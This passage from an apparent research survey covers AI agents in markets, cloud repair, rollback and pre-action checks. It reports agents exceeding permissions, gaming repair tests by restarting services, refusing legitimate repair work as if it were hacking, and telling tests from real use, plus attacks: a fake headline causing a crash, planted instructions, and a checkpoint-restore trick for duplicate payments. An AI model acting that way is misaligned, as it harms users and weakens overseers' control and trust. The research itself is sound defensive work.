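where $F_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\lambda_t$ is the effect of one share on the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold in a turbulent market. Other traders buy when the share is cheap, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar below $100.

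A rough calculation shows that the price falls further when the same number of shares is sold faster. If somebody sells $r$ shares a second, the price falls until the other traders buy at the same rate, which happens when it is $r/80$ dollars too low. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell 2.6%. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold the same 120,000, but if they all react to one headline, they sell within a single four-minute decision cycle. That is 500 shares a second, which should lower the price by about $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, at around 9.6%, probably because each agent sells in one large order and the selling comes in bursts.

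Wang and Saxena tested one shock caused by an attacker and two that were not. The table gives the average of the deepest falls in each run, with 400 agents:

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini | Any model, with order freeze and loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline (attack) | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Large seller (no attacker) | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
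| Crash that begins elsewhere (no attacker) | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

In the last two rows, the agents make a moderate fall worse by following their model's reaction to the price. Each sale is within the agent's authority and its limit of 600 shares, and a broker could trace it, so an auditor who examined any one agent would find nothing wrong. A limit on all the agents together would have prevented the damage, but no single customer can set one.

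The last column combines two controls that work without the model. A sharp fall in price freezes new orders for ten minutes, and an agent that has lost 3% has to stop trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss rule with the usual stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same threshold, the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of selling pushed more agents over the threshold. The pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not help with the headline because it never started in 300 runs. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%.

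The exact figures depend on choices in the simulation. The simulated market is about as deep as that for a thinly traded share. When agents make decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crash the market after the headline in 13% of runs instead of all runs. The agents' behaviour in each situation also comes from just nine answers. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the large seller's trades into a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, and 800 Gemini agents did so in anywhere from 0% to 100%. The result for the headline is much more certain, because two of the models sold every time. The finding that agents amplify falls without any attacker holds for DeepSeek in every variation tried on the crash that begins elsewhere, but is unreliable for Gemini.

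### Repairing cloud systems

Tests of agents in cloud operations usually have no attacker. The tester runs an application on Kubernetes, introduces a fault, and asks the agent to find it and often to repair it. Because no attacker is influencing the agent, these tests provide better evidence of the damage agents cause on their own.

Later tests followed the model of AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025. Fu and colleagues count 48 tasks in AIOpsLab. *AOI* (2026), which used a version with 86, classifies only 13 of them as repairs; in the rest, the agent has to detect, locate or explain a fault. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench does so if the alert clears. An agent could therefore pass either test by restarting a payment service whose cache keeps growing, without fixing the cause of the growth.

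*SREGym* (2026) tests agents on 90 problems and adds distracting background faults. When agents diagnosed the fault correctly, they repaired it in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they still repaired it in 22–62%. Some noticed that the fault persisted and tried another explanation, while others recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. The second approach is worrying in a live system, because an agent that does not know why a change worked cannot predict what else the change affects.

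Newer tests have raised the standard for a repair:

| Test | Size | What counts as a repair | Checks for damage elsewhere | Checks that the repair lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 tasks | Every service is running | No | No |
| ITBench | 42 cloud tasks | The alert clears | No | No |
| *SREGym* | 90 tasks | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No | No |
| Incident-Arena, from Fu and colleagues | 20 tasks | Service stays fast and reliable under traffic | Yes | Yes, after a restart or a repeat of the trigger |

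Incident-Arena runs real open-source business software, such as an online shop, and an imitation of the messaging service Slack. The agent has an hour and limited permissions to repair a fault. After it finishes, traffic continues for three minutes while a checker measures errors and delays. The checker then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also confirms that protected data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. An agent that restored normal speed by deleting a backlog of waiting orders would therefore fail.

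Fu and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and harness about 3,000 times in total, and the best passed 64.3% of its attempts. The test dates from October 2026 and used recent models, but it had only 20 tasks, which the designers chose to be hard. The failures include wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else. Some models also refused to do the work because they mistook it for hacking. If three retries did not help, the attempt scored zero, even though the agent had harmed nothing.

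### Harm done by a repair

A success rate lumps together the agent that changes nothing and the agent that makes an outage worse. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measure the difference. They run the same application with the same sequence of faults twice, once with the agent and once with nobody intervening. For each run they add up the traffic that suffered:

$$D = \int \min\{1,\, e(t) + \ell(t)\}\, q(t)\, dt,$$

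where $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second, $e(t)$ the share that fail and $\ell(t)$ the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds. The agent's result is $D_{\text{agent}}/D_{\text{no action}}$. If 10,000 requests would have suffered without the agent and 12,000 suffered with it, the ratio is 120%, and the company would have done better to leave the system alone.

They also calculate the share of interventions that were out of bounds,

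$$\text{Risk} = \frac{n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{forb}}}{n_{\text{exec}} + n_{\text{forb}}},$$

where $n_{\text{exec}}$ counts the changes the agent made, $n_{\text{out}}$ those that touched services unrelated to the incident, and $n_{\text{forb}}$ its attempts at forbidden operations, such as reading protected secrets. This is close to a direct measurement of the first and third parts of the working definition, authority and limits.

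SRE-Marathon is also harder than the earlier tests because about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at a time, and the agent has to work out from a stream of alerts which symptoms belong together. For each fault, the agent gets a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for a repair. One attempt at a forbidden operation halves the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was active. An agent that grouped every fault correctly, located half of them and repaired none would score 50, so the best score does not imply that the agent repaired many faults.

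Time pressure explains some of this. The agent gets at most 110 seconds each time it runs, and every fault disappears on its own after four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues say they designed the schedule to strain agents, and a normal hour in a data centre is much quieter. On *SREGym*, where the agent faces one problem at a time, they report repair success rates of up to 78.5%.

Fu and colleagues collect further results on unsafe repairs. In the R2Act study, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In DBA-Bench, which uses a live PostgreSQL database, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Another team gave coding agents vague instructions for operations work, and the agents went beyond what they had permission to do in 56–68% of runs. None of these failures required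 an attacker. The figures cannot be averaged because the tasks and definitions of "unsafe" differ, but each suggests that agents are better at diagnosing a problem than at choosing a safe fix.

Replay tests, which use recorded faults, measure only the first of these abilities. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 such cases, which agents can investigate but not repair. Fu and colleagues report that root-cause accuracy reached 76%, but agents completed the chain of supporting evidence in only 38% of cases. A correct guess is harmless in a replay, but in a live system the same guess might lead an agent to change the wrong server on another day.

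Very few of these tests reward an agent for leaving a healthy system alone. Of the live repair tests that Fu and colleagues compare, only AIOpsLab includes some cases without a fault, and Incident-Arena has none. ORCA-bench, which uses recordings, has 195. Cases without a fault matter because monitoring systems raise false alarms, and an agent tested only on broken systems has had no chance to show that it can tell when nothing is wrong.

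Bilal and colleagues reviewed the research on network and cloud agents up to August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that had been evaluated. Nobody had tested any of them through a complete sequence in which the agent proposes a change, an independent check approves it, the agent carries it out and the system then rolls it back. Eight of the systems only read data or gave advice. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, and four of those had been tried only in controlled settings. The team did not have two people classify each paper separately, so the counts could be off by a system or two, but the finding that none had a full test is unlikely to be wrong by much. The review covers only networks and cloud services, so it is not evidence about power grids or water plants.

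### From a test score to a live system

Every agent in a sandbox starts from the same state, so a tester can change one thing and attribute the difference to it. Wang and Saxena used this method to show that the order freeze stopped the crashes, and Chen and colleagues used it to compare one model in two harnesses. No incident report allows such a comparison, as the dispute over Amazon's Kiro showed.

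A company that wants a failure rate for its own agent has to supply numbers that no sandbox contains. Suppose that a share $a$ of its tasks involves an attack, that attacks succeed at a rate $s$, and that the agent makes a harmful mistake in a share $u$ of the remaining tasks. The overall rate is

$$a s + (1-a)u.$$

If one task in 10,000 involved an attack, half the attacks succeeded, and the agent made a harmful mistake in 1% of ordinary tasks, a million tasks would include 50 successful attacks and about 10,000 harmful mistakes. These numbers are invented, and a successful attack may do far more harm than a typical mistake because the attacker picks the target. Still, a company exposed mainly to ordinary errors cannot rely on a high score against attackers as evidence that an agent is safe, and FinVault does not estimate $u$, the rate of harmful mistakes in ordinary tasks.

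An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fu and colleagues removed obvious clues from their instructions, but an agent may still recognize the test from the sandbox itself.

The bank and cloud tests also put one agent in the systems of a single user or company, so they miss damage to outside systems that depend on the broken one. An agent that restored the missing directory entry in a sandbox containing only DynamoDB would have passed after three minutes of normal traffic, although the real disruption lasted almost twelve hours after that repair.

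## Experiments on undoing an agent's changes

A tester can reset a sandbox after every run because nobody else uses it and nothing leaves it. A live system has other users and sends out messages and payments, so undoing an agent's change there takes more than restoring a saved copy. Since 2025, several research teams have built software that attempts to undo such changes.

### Five classes of reversibility

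The example of a public message whose readers remember it after its deletion came from *Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi. They sort tool calls into five classes and suggest what an agent may do in each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the old state back exactly | Act, then notify someone |
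| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

An agent can restore the old state exactly only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without help, and nobody outside the system has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details. The audit log contains the old account number, which meets the first condition. But if the agent's login cannot edit the record again, or the bank has already paid into the new account, the agent cannot restore the old state exactly.

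A call with several effects is classed by its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A company can lower the class of some calls, but never of a disclosure, by saving the old state, if the software confirms the save before the call runs.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only 49 are restorable or compensable. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool.

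The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but Sufi gave that rating to two tools. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it. A company cannot settle those questions from a tool's name, so it would have to check each tool on its own system before letting an agent rely on an undo.

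Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests to see what a gate based on the classes would do. Attackers had planted instructions in 949. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The gate would have requested approval before that action in all 29 cases, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895.

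All 11 extra cases depend on how the gate treats web visits. Visiting a page can send data to whoever owns the address, so the gate treats a visit as a possible leak once the agent has read other data. If it treats visits as ordinary reading, it catches 18 cases, the same as the simpler rule. The result therefore supports watching web requests more than it supports the five classes. Both rules also produce too many approval requests. Of 770 successful runs without an attack, 651 would have stopped at least once for approval. The recordings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a refusal.

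### When a colleague has edited the file since

An undo can also destroy work the agent never touched. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and tried three ways of removing the agent's change. The simplest restores the original file from a saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

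| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

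A test that compared the final file with the original would give the first method a perfect score, including in the two cases where it erased the colleague's work. A recovery test must therefore also check that later legitimate changes survived.

A similar problem occurs in the version-control program Git. If a colleague makes a commit after the agent's, the usual command for going back one commit removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In a SQLite database, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the colleague's row.

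A conditional reversal, which changes a row back only if it still contains the agent's value, avoided this. In the SQLite tests, it restored the right row when somebody had edited a different row, and did nothing when somebody had edited the row the agent changed. Cancelling the flight booking in the saga example requires the same care.

Some undo commands failed even when no colleague was involved. When the agent recorded a version during an unfinished merge, Git's documented undo restored the files but lost the markers of the merge, which contradicts the draft R1 label. Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often an undo fails. They also made the changes one at a time. A colleague who saves a file between the check and the restoration could still lose work.

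### Keeping a repair only if the system is no worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an undo mechanism for agents that repair cloud systems. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of at most 20 commands. Before each change, the software saves the old state of the affected resource on a stack. A fourth agent can then undo the changes in reverse order by restoring the saved states.

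STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by comparing the system's severity before and after:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L.$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. The repair commits if

$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}}),$$

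and otherwise STRATUS undoes all of it. Since a committed repair never raises severity and an undone one leaves it where it was, severity after any number of repairs is no higher than at the start. The argument is an induction like Clark and Wilson's.

The guarantee applies only between repairs, so the system can get worse during one. In one of the team's examples, the agent stops a program, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and returns to 15 when STRATUS undoes the repair. Customers would be exposed to the system at severity 30, even though the other agents never see it in that state.

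The proof also assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent writes at a time. STRATUS supports the first assumption by refusing commands it cannot reverse or replacing them with reversible ones. For example, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup volume instead. That rule would have saved PocketOS's database if the agent could have reached Railway only through such a tool. STRATUS supports the second assumption with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents, so an engineer who fixes the same setting by hand during a repair could lose the fix when STRATUS restores the old value.

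With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69% of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent solved 46%. On ITBench's 18 problems, STRATUS solved 50% and the best competing agent 9%. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks, because STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting the failing programs, which cleared the test's artificial faults but would not fix a real configuration error.

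The researchers also removed parts of STRATUS and reran the AIOpsLab problems. It solved 2 of 13 when limited to one attempt, 3 when it could retry but had to start from the state left by the previous attempt, and 9 when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and current models would probably need fewer retries than GPT-4o did, but the comparison suggests that failed repairs hinder later ones.

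A severity score includes only the problems someone chose to measure. If an agent sped up checkout by switching off fraud screening, the alerts would clear and STRATUS would commit the change. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn of the same weakness in communications networks. A service can still look healthy after an agent repeats an external action, applies half of a change or enters a fallback mode that relaxes a policy. They propose that each service have its own list of what to check, record and recover.

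### Checking the result before keeping it

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun and colleagues propose that an agent's work commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every "semantic invariant", a requirement about what the result means. For example, an invariant might require that an analysis of 2024 sales use only 2024 records.

Their working version analyses data. For each step, one agent first explores the files with code that cannot change them and summarises what it finds. The main agent then writes and runs code for the step. Before keeping the result, the system looks for execution errors, asks a language model to criticise the work, and measures whether the code depends on the evidence. For this last check, a small separate model calculates a confidence score,

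$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to the $i$th of $n$ word fragments in the code. It does so once with the summary in view and once without. If the summary makes little difference, the code may rest on a guess, and the agent has to try again. The system discards the failed attempt's files and text so that later steps cannot use them.

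On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. The gap was about three points with the stronger GLM-5.2. In one subject area, the system's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed steps stay in the agent's files and memory. This agrees with the STRATUS result that leftovers from failed attempts do harm.

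These experiments test the commit rule only weakly. The system lost about a quarter of the available marks, so wrong results presumably passed its checks. None of the tasks involved a payment or a message, so the system only ever had to reverse changes to its own files.

### Restoring the agent along with its files

An agent's working text describes the files it has changed, so restoring only the files or only the text leaves the two in disagreement. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore both. Their software saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision:

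$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the text the model is working from and $s_t$ the state of the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can look through short descriptions of its checkpoints and choose one. It writes a note on what went wrong, and the software restores the text and files from that moment and adds the note to the text.

The team tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet together. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers then left out one part at a time:

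| What the agent gets back when it rewinds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Old files, old text and the note | 87.8% |
| Old files and the note | 65.9% |
| Nothing, because it cannot rewind | 62.2% |
| Old files and old text | 51.2% |
| Old text and the note | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. An agent with its old text and the new files relies on an outdated description of the files. An agent without the note has forgotten its mistake and may repeat it.

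In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and list some image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it was to leave unchanged. Without rewinding, it used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files, then created new broken files that were not identical to the originals. Restarting the whole task restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and 26 restarts did not produce a complete solution. With the full version of AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the moment before it, kept the repairs and finished the task.

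The 82 tasks favour rewinding, because the team built them around shared files and ordinary operations that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each failed submission on the 82 tasks, the agent also learns the first requirement it has not met, a hint that a company's live systems seldom provide.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. When it returns to a checkpoint, it reads the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so it does not repeat their outside effects. But a payment made after the checkpoint is not reversed, even though the step that made it disappears from the agent's working text. Unless the note mentions the payment, the agent may send it again.

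### Holding messages and payments until the end

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by delaying outside effects. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy that nobody else can see, and its messages and other outward actions wait in a queue called the outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message came from. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks everything together. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox; otherwise it discards both. The cash machine follows a similar rule for a single withdrawal when it saves its records before opening the drawer.

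Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single tool call. In the team's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the secret into the message. Cordon can trace the message back to the log and hold the message, even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

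The researchers tested 45 workflows with a risk of this general kind, including hidden changes to sensitive settings and mass deletions. With no protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the team built the workflows around risks that emerge across several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch, so its perfect score does not predict a perfect score on problems devised by others.

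Separate tests compared Cordon's rollback with ordinary Git commands. In each trial, an agent made a bad change, the software undid it, and a program checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about four milliseconds. Git's restore and reset commands passed none, because they left behind new, untracked files. Adding a clean-up command raised the number of passes to 12, but Git still did not restore changed file permissions. Keeping files in Git may therefore not be enough for a company to undo an agent's work.

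Cordon increased the average workflow time from 26 to 31 seconds when the test approved every request. When the test rejected risky requests, the average was 24 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. On small samples of ordinary tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

An outbox works better for messages than for tasks that depend on a reply. An agent that must pay a deposit, receive a booking number and then use that number cannot hold the payment until the end. It has to commit in stages, and once the deposit is paid it cannot be rolled back. Cordon also protects only against actions that pass through it. A plugin that contacts a bank by another route bypasses both the queue and the check.

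### Compensating for what has already gone out

Compensation may be the only way to repair an effect that has left the system. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents that plan together. Each operation has a compensating action. The software stores these actions, the agents' results and the links between operations outside the models' context, so a long conversation cannot push them out. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM uses the links to find the hotel and train bookings that depended on it and cancels them in reverse order. Separate agents with short, focused instructions check the plans, because a model often misses its own mistakes.

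The links could prevent unnecessary work, since a hotel booked for the following week may not need cancelling if only the outbound flight changes. Chang and Geng report that their system kept plans more consistent when circumstances changed. Their scenarios include cooking a Thanksgiving dinner and getting people to a wedding after a traffic alert. These test whether agents can revise a schedule, which is easier than getting a refund from a hotel.

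They also describe compensation as a return to the original state, which sagas don't guarantee. After a cancellation, a hotel may keep the deposit, and somebody else may have taken the last room in the meantime. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, such a booking is R2 at best, and only if the company knows the cancellation fee in advance and accepts it.

### Paying again after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no memory of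 paying, so it makes up a new reference number and sends the money again. The bank accepts both transfers because their reference numbers differ. Bob can repeat the trick for as long as the harness keeps restoring the agent.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Ten runs are enough here because the mechanism is direct. The bank recognised duplicates only by the reference, and the restored agent wrote a new reference.

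A key that the accounting system issues and stores outside the agent, as in the invoice example, would prevent this duplicate, but developers have to add such keys themselves. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported resent emails, repeated charges and tools that ran again after an approval. Some of these reports concern tools that ran twice without any restore, so the problem is not limited to restores.

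Restoring an agent can also give it back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a point before it used the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but a server that kept its own list of used tokens refused it every time.

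ACRFence, the proposed defence, would record every irreversible tool call in a log that survives the restore. When the restored agent makes a new call, a second language model compares it with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old reply without repeating the action. If the purpose has changed, such as when the money would go to somebody else, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns the agent about tokens it has already used. Zheng and colleagues had not built or tested ACRFence when they published. The second model could mistake a second $500 instalment for a repeat of the first, or an attacker could word a duplicate so that it looks new.

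Cordon has a simpler rule for crashes, which is to resend an action it has already released only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up on ACRFence with a machine-checked model of what resuming an agent should guarantee, tests of five frameworks with three kinds of storage, and a fix for the software that saves checkpoints. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) argues that none of this earlier work is a comprehensive security analysis of checkpoints and rollback.

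### How far rollback can carry safety

Researchers disagree about how much autonomy an undo mechanism justifies. Chen, Pan and colleagues want agents to repair live cloud systems without human intervention. They think undo makes this reasonable because an agent that cannot leave the system worse off can try an ambitious repair, see what happens and try another. Waghmare and Sufi answer that an undo command alone does not justify autonomy. They would also require a saved state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for other people's later work, and no irreversible effects outside the system.

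Much of the disagreement arises because the teams are considering different kinds of work. Kubernetes settings mostly meet the conditions for an undo, since the cluster stores a description of each resource and can return to an earlier version, but payments and emails do not meet them. If the draft labels are roughly right, rollback and compensation together cover about a quarter of the tools that change anything. An agent confined to those tools could reasonably have more freedom than one with access to a bank account.

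Rollback also does not change the agent's judgment. Restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, because in most of the others it would have followed the same faulty plan again. The AgentRewind results show that a note about the failure helps, but a note can also mislead. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, criticise AgentRewind for not modelling which remembered facts are still true after a restore. For example, if an agent notes that it has saved a report and then rewinds to a point before the save, the note is false.

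Yu and colleagues' system keeps general lessons, such as how a tool behaves, and treats anything that depended on an undone action as history for the agent to check again. A reviewer periodically examines the run, so recovery does not depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. When the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, to preserve as much finished work as possible. They report gains of up to 6.57 percentage points in average success rate across three tests. They also prove that the best possible version of their method does at least as well as more limited kinds of rollback, but the proof does not show that a real reviewer will choose the right moment or checkpoint.

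After a rewind, the saved report is gone, but the $500 is still in Bob's account. The agent therefore has to discard its record of the report, or it will look for something that no longer exists, but keep its record of the payment. Records of what has left the system have to survive every restore, and they are safer in a log that the harness writes than in a note that the model may fail to make.

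## Experiments on checks before an action takes effect

Mistaken payments and other external effects are safer to stop before the commit than to repair afterwards. Six kinds of check can help, and an action meets them in roughly this order:

| Check | How it works | Example for an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's login allows only what the task needs | It can pay suppliers but cannot edit their bank details |
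| Fixed rules | Software compares the action with limits on amounts and targets | Any payment over $5,000 stops |
| Dry run | Software tries the action on a copy, or works out its effects | A clerk sees the ledger as it would look afterwards |
| Model's judgement | A second language model reads the action in context | The model notices that the clerk asked for a quote, not a payment |
| Person's approval | Someone allows or refuses the action | A manager approves a new supplier |
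| Staged rollout | The change starts with a small share of the system | Three of 300 invoices go out first |

All of these checks can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Narrow permissions

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, normally works in a restricted area of the user's computer. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it needs permission for anything else, including network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of use inside OpenAI: 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within these limits, and only the other 720 needed a decision. A payments agent would benefit less from such limits, because most of its useful actions reach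 an outside system.

Permissions can widen when one agent delegates work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each handoff may remove powers but never add them. If the people and agents in a chain hold the sets of powers $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the last agent can use only

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

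Suppose a clerk may pay any approved supplier up to $5,000, and the clerk's planning agent may pay only cleaning companies. An agent that receives work from the planner can then pay only approved cleaning companies, and only up to $5,000, even if its own login would allow more. In Tallam's trials, the software applied this rule correctly every time and took a few millionths of a second per decision, but the trials did not include a live agent.

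### Fixed rules on amounts and targets

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the agent's model to reconsider.

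The researchers tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, giving it 25 kinds of risky instructions, with 30 of each kind. The rules caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs and added only milliseconds of delay. However, the researchers had written the rules after reading descriptions of the risks. They also inspected the 333 programs the rules flagged and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. When a language model wrote the rules from a sample of the cases, they caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

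In a test on household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. None of the tests involved money, so the transfer rule is only an illustration.

Rules applied to one request at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential records and later sends a message outside the company. Each action may be allowed on its own, so the rule has to depend on what the agent read earlier.

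### Dry runs and the search for a way back

A full dry run carries out an action on a copy of the system and compares the result with what the user wanted. Running the Prisma command on a copy of the developer's database would have shown 22 empty tables. But copies are expensive, and a copy of a ledger cannot show how a bank or supplier would respond.

POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues that grades tool calls by reversibility, takes a cheaper approach. Before allowing a change, it searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it. A person first lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses or compensates for it and what would be lost. The software checks this list against the current records and gives each step $u$ of the undo sequence $\pi$ a score from 0 to 1. The sequence scores only as well as its weakest step:

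$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks an action if its score is below 0.80. A plan that combines a booking change scoring 0.99 with a payment scoring 0.81 because of a cancellation fee would pass. Adding an email, which scores 0, would block the whole plan. POLAR does not simulate the state after the action or test whether the undo sequence works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on a later version of τ-bench, which adds a telecoms company to the airline and the shop. Each model made 150 attempts in each setting, with and without POLAR. The average task score rose with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models, but the score of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model without POLAR, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Its score on shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

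In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request even when they are irreversible. In a separate comparison on airline tasks, the full version improved the score by 0.080, while a version that found almost no undo sequences, and so refused nearly every change, improved it by 0.087. The benefit may therefore come from refusing more actions rather than from the search for undo sequences. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

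*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a dry run. It places the agent in a virtual machine and checks file changes and network requests as they leave. The same check covers tool calls and scripts that the agent wrote itself. A fixed policy first blocks any action that a rule forbids. It then releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to see the data. KAIROS holds all other actions while the agent continues on a private copy.

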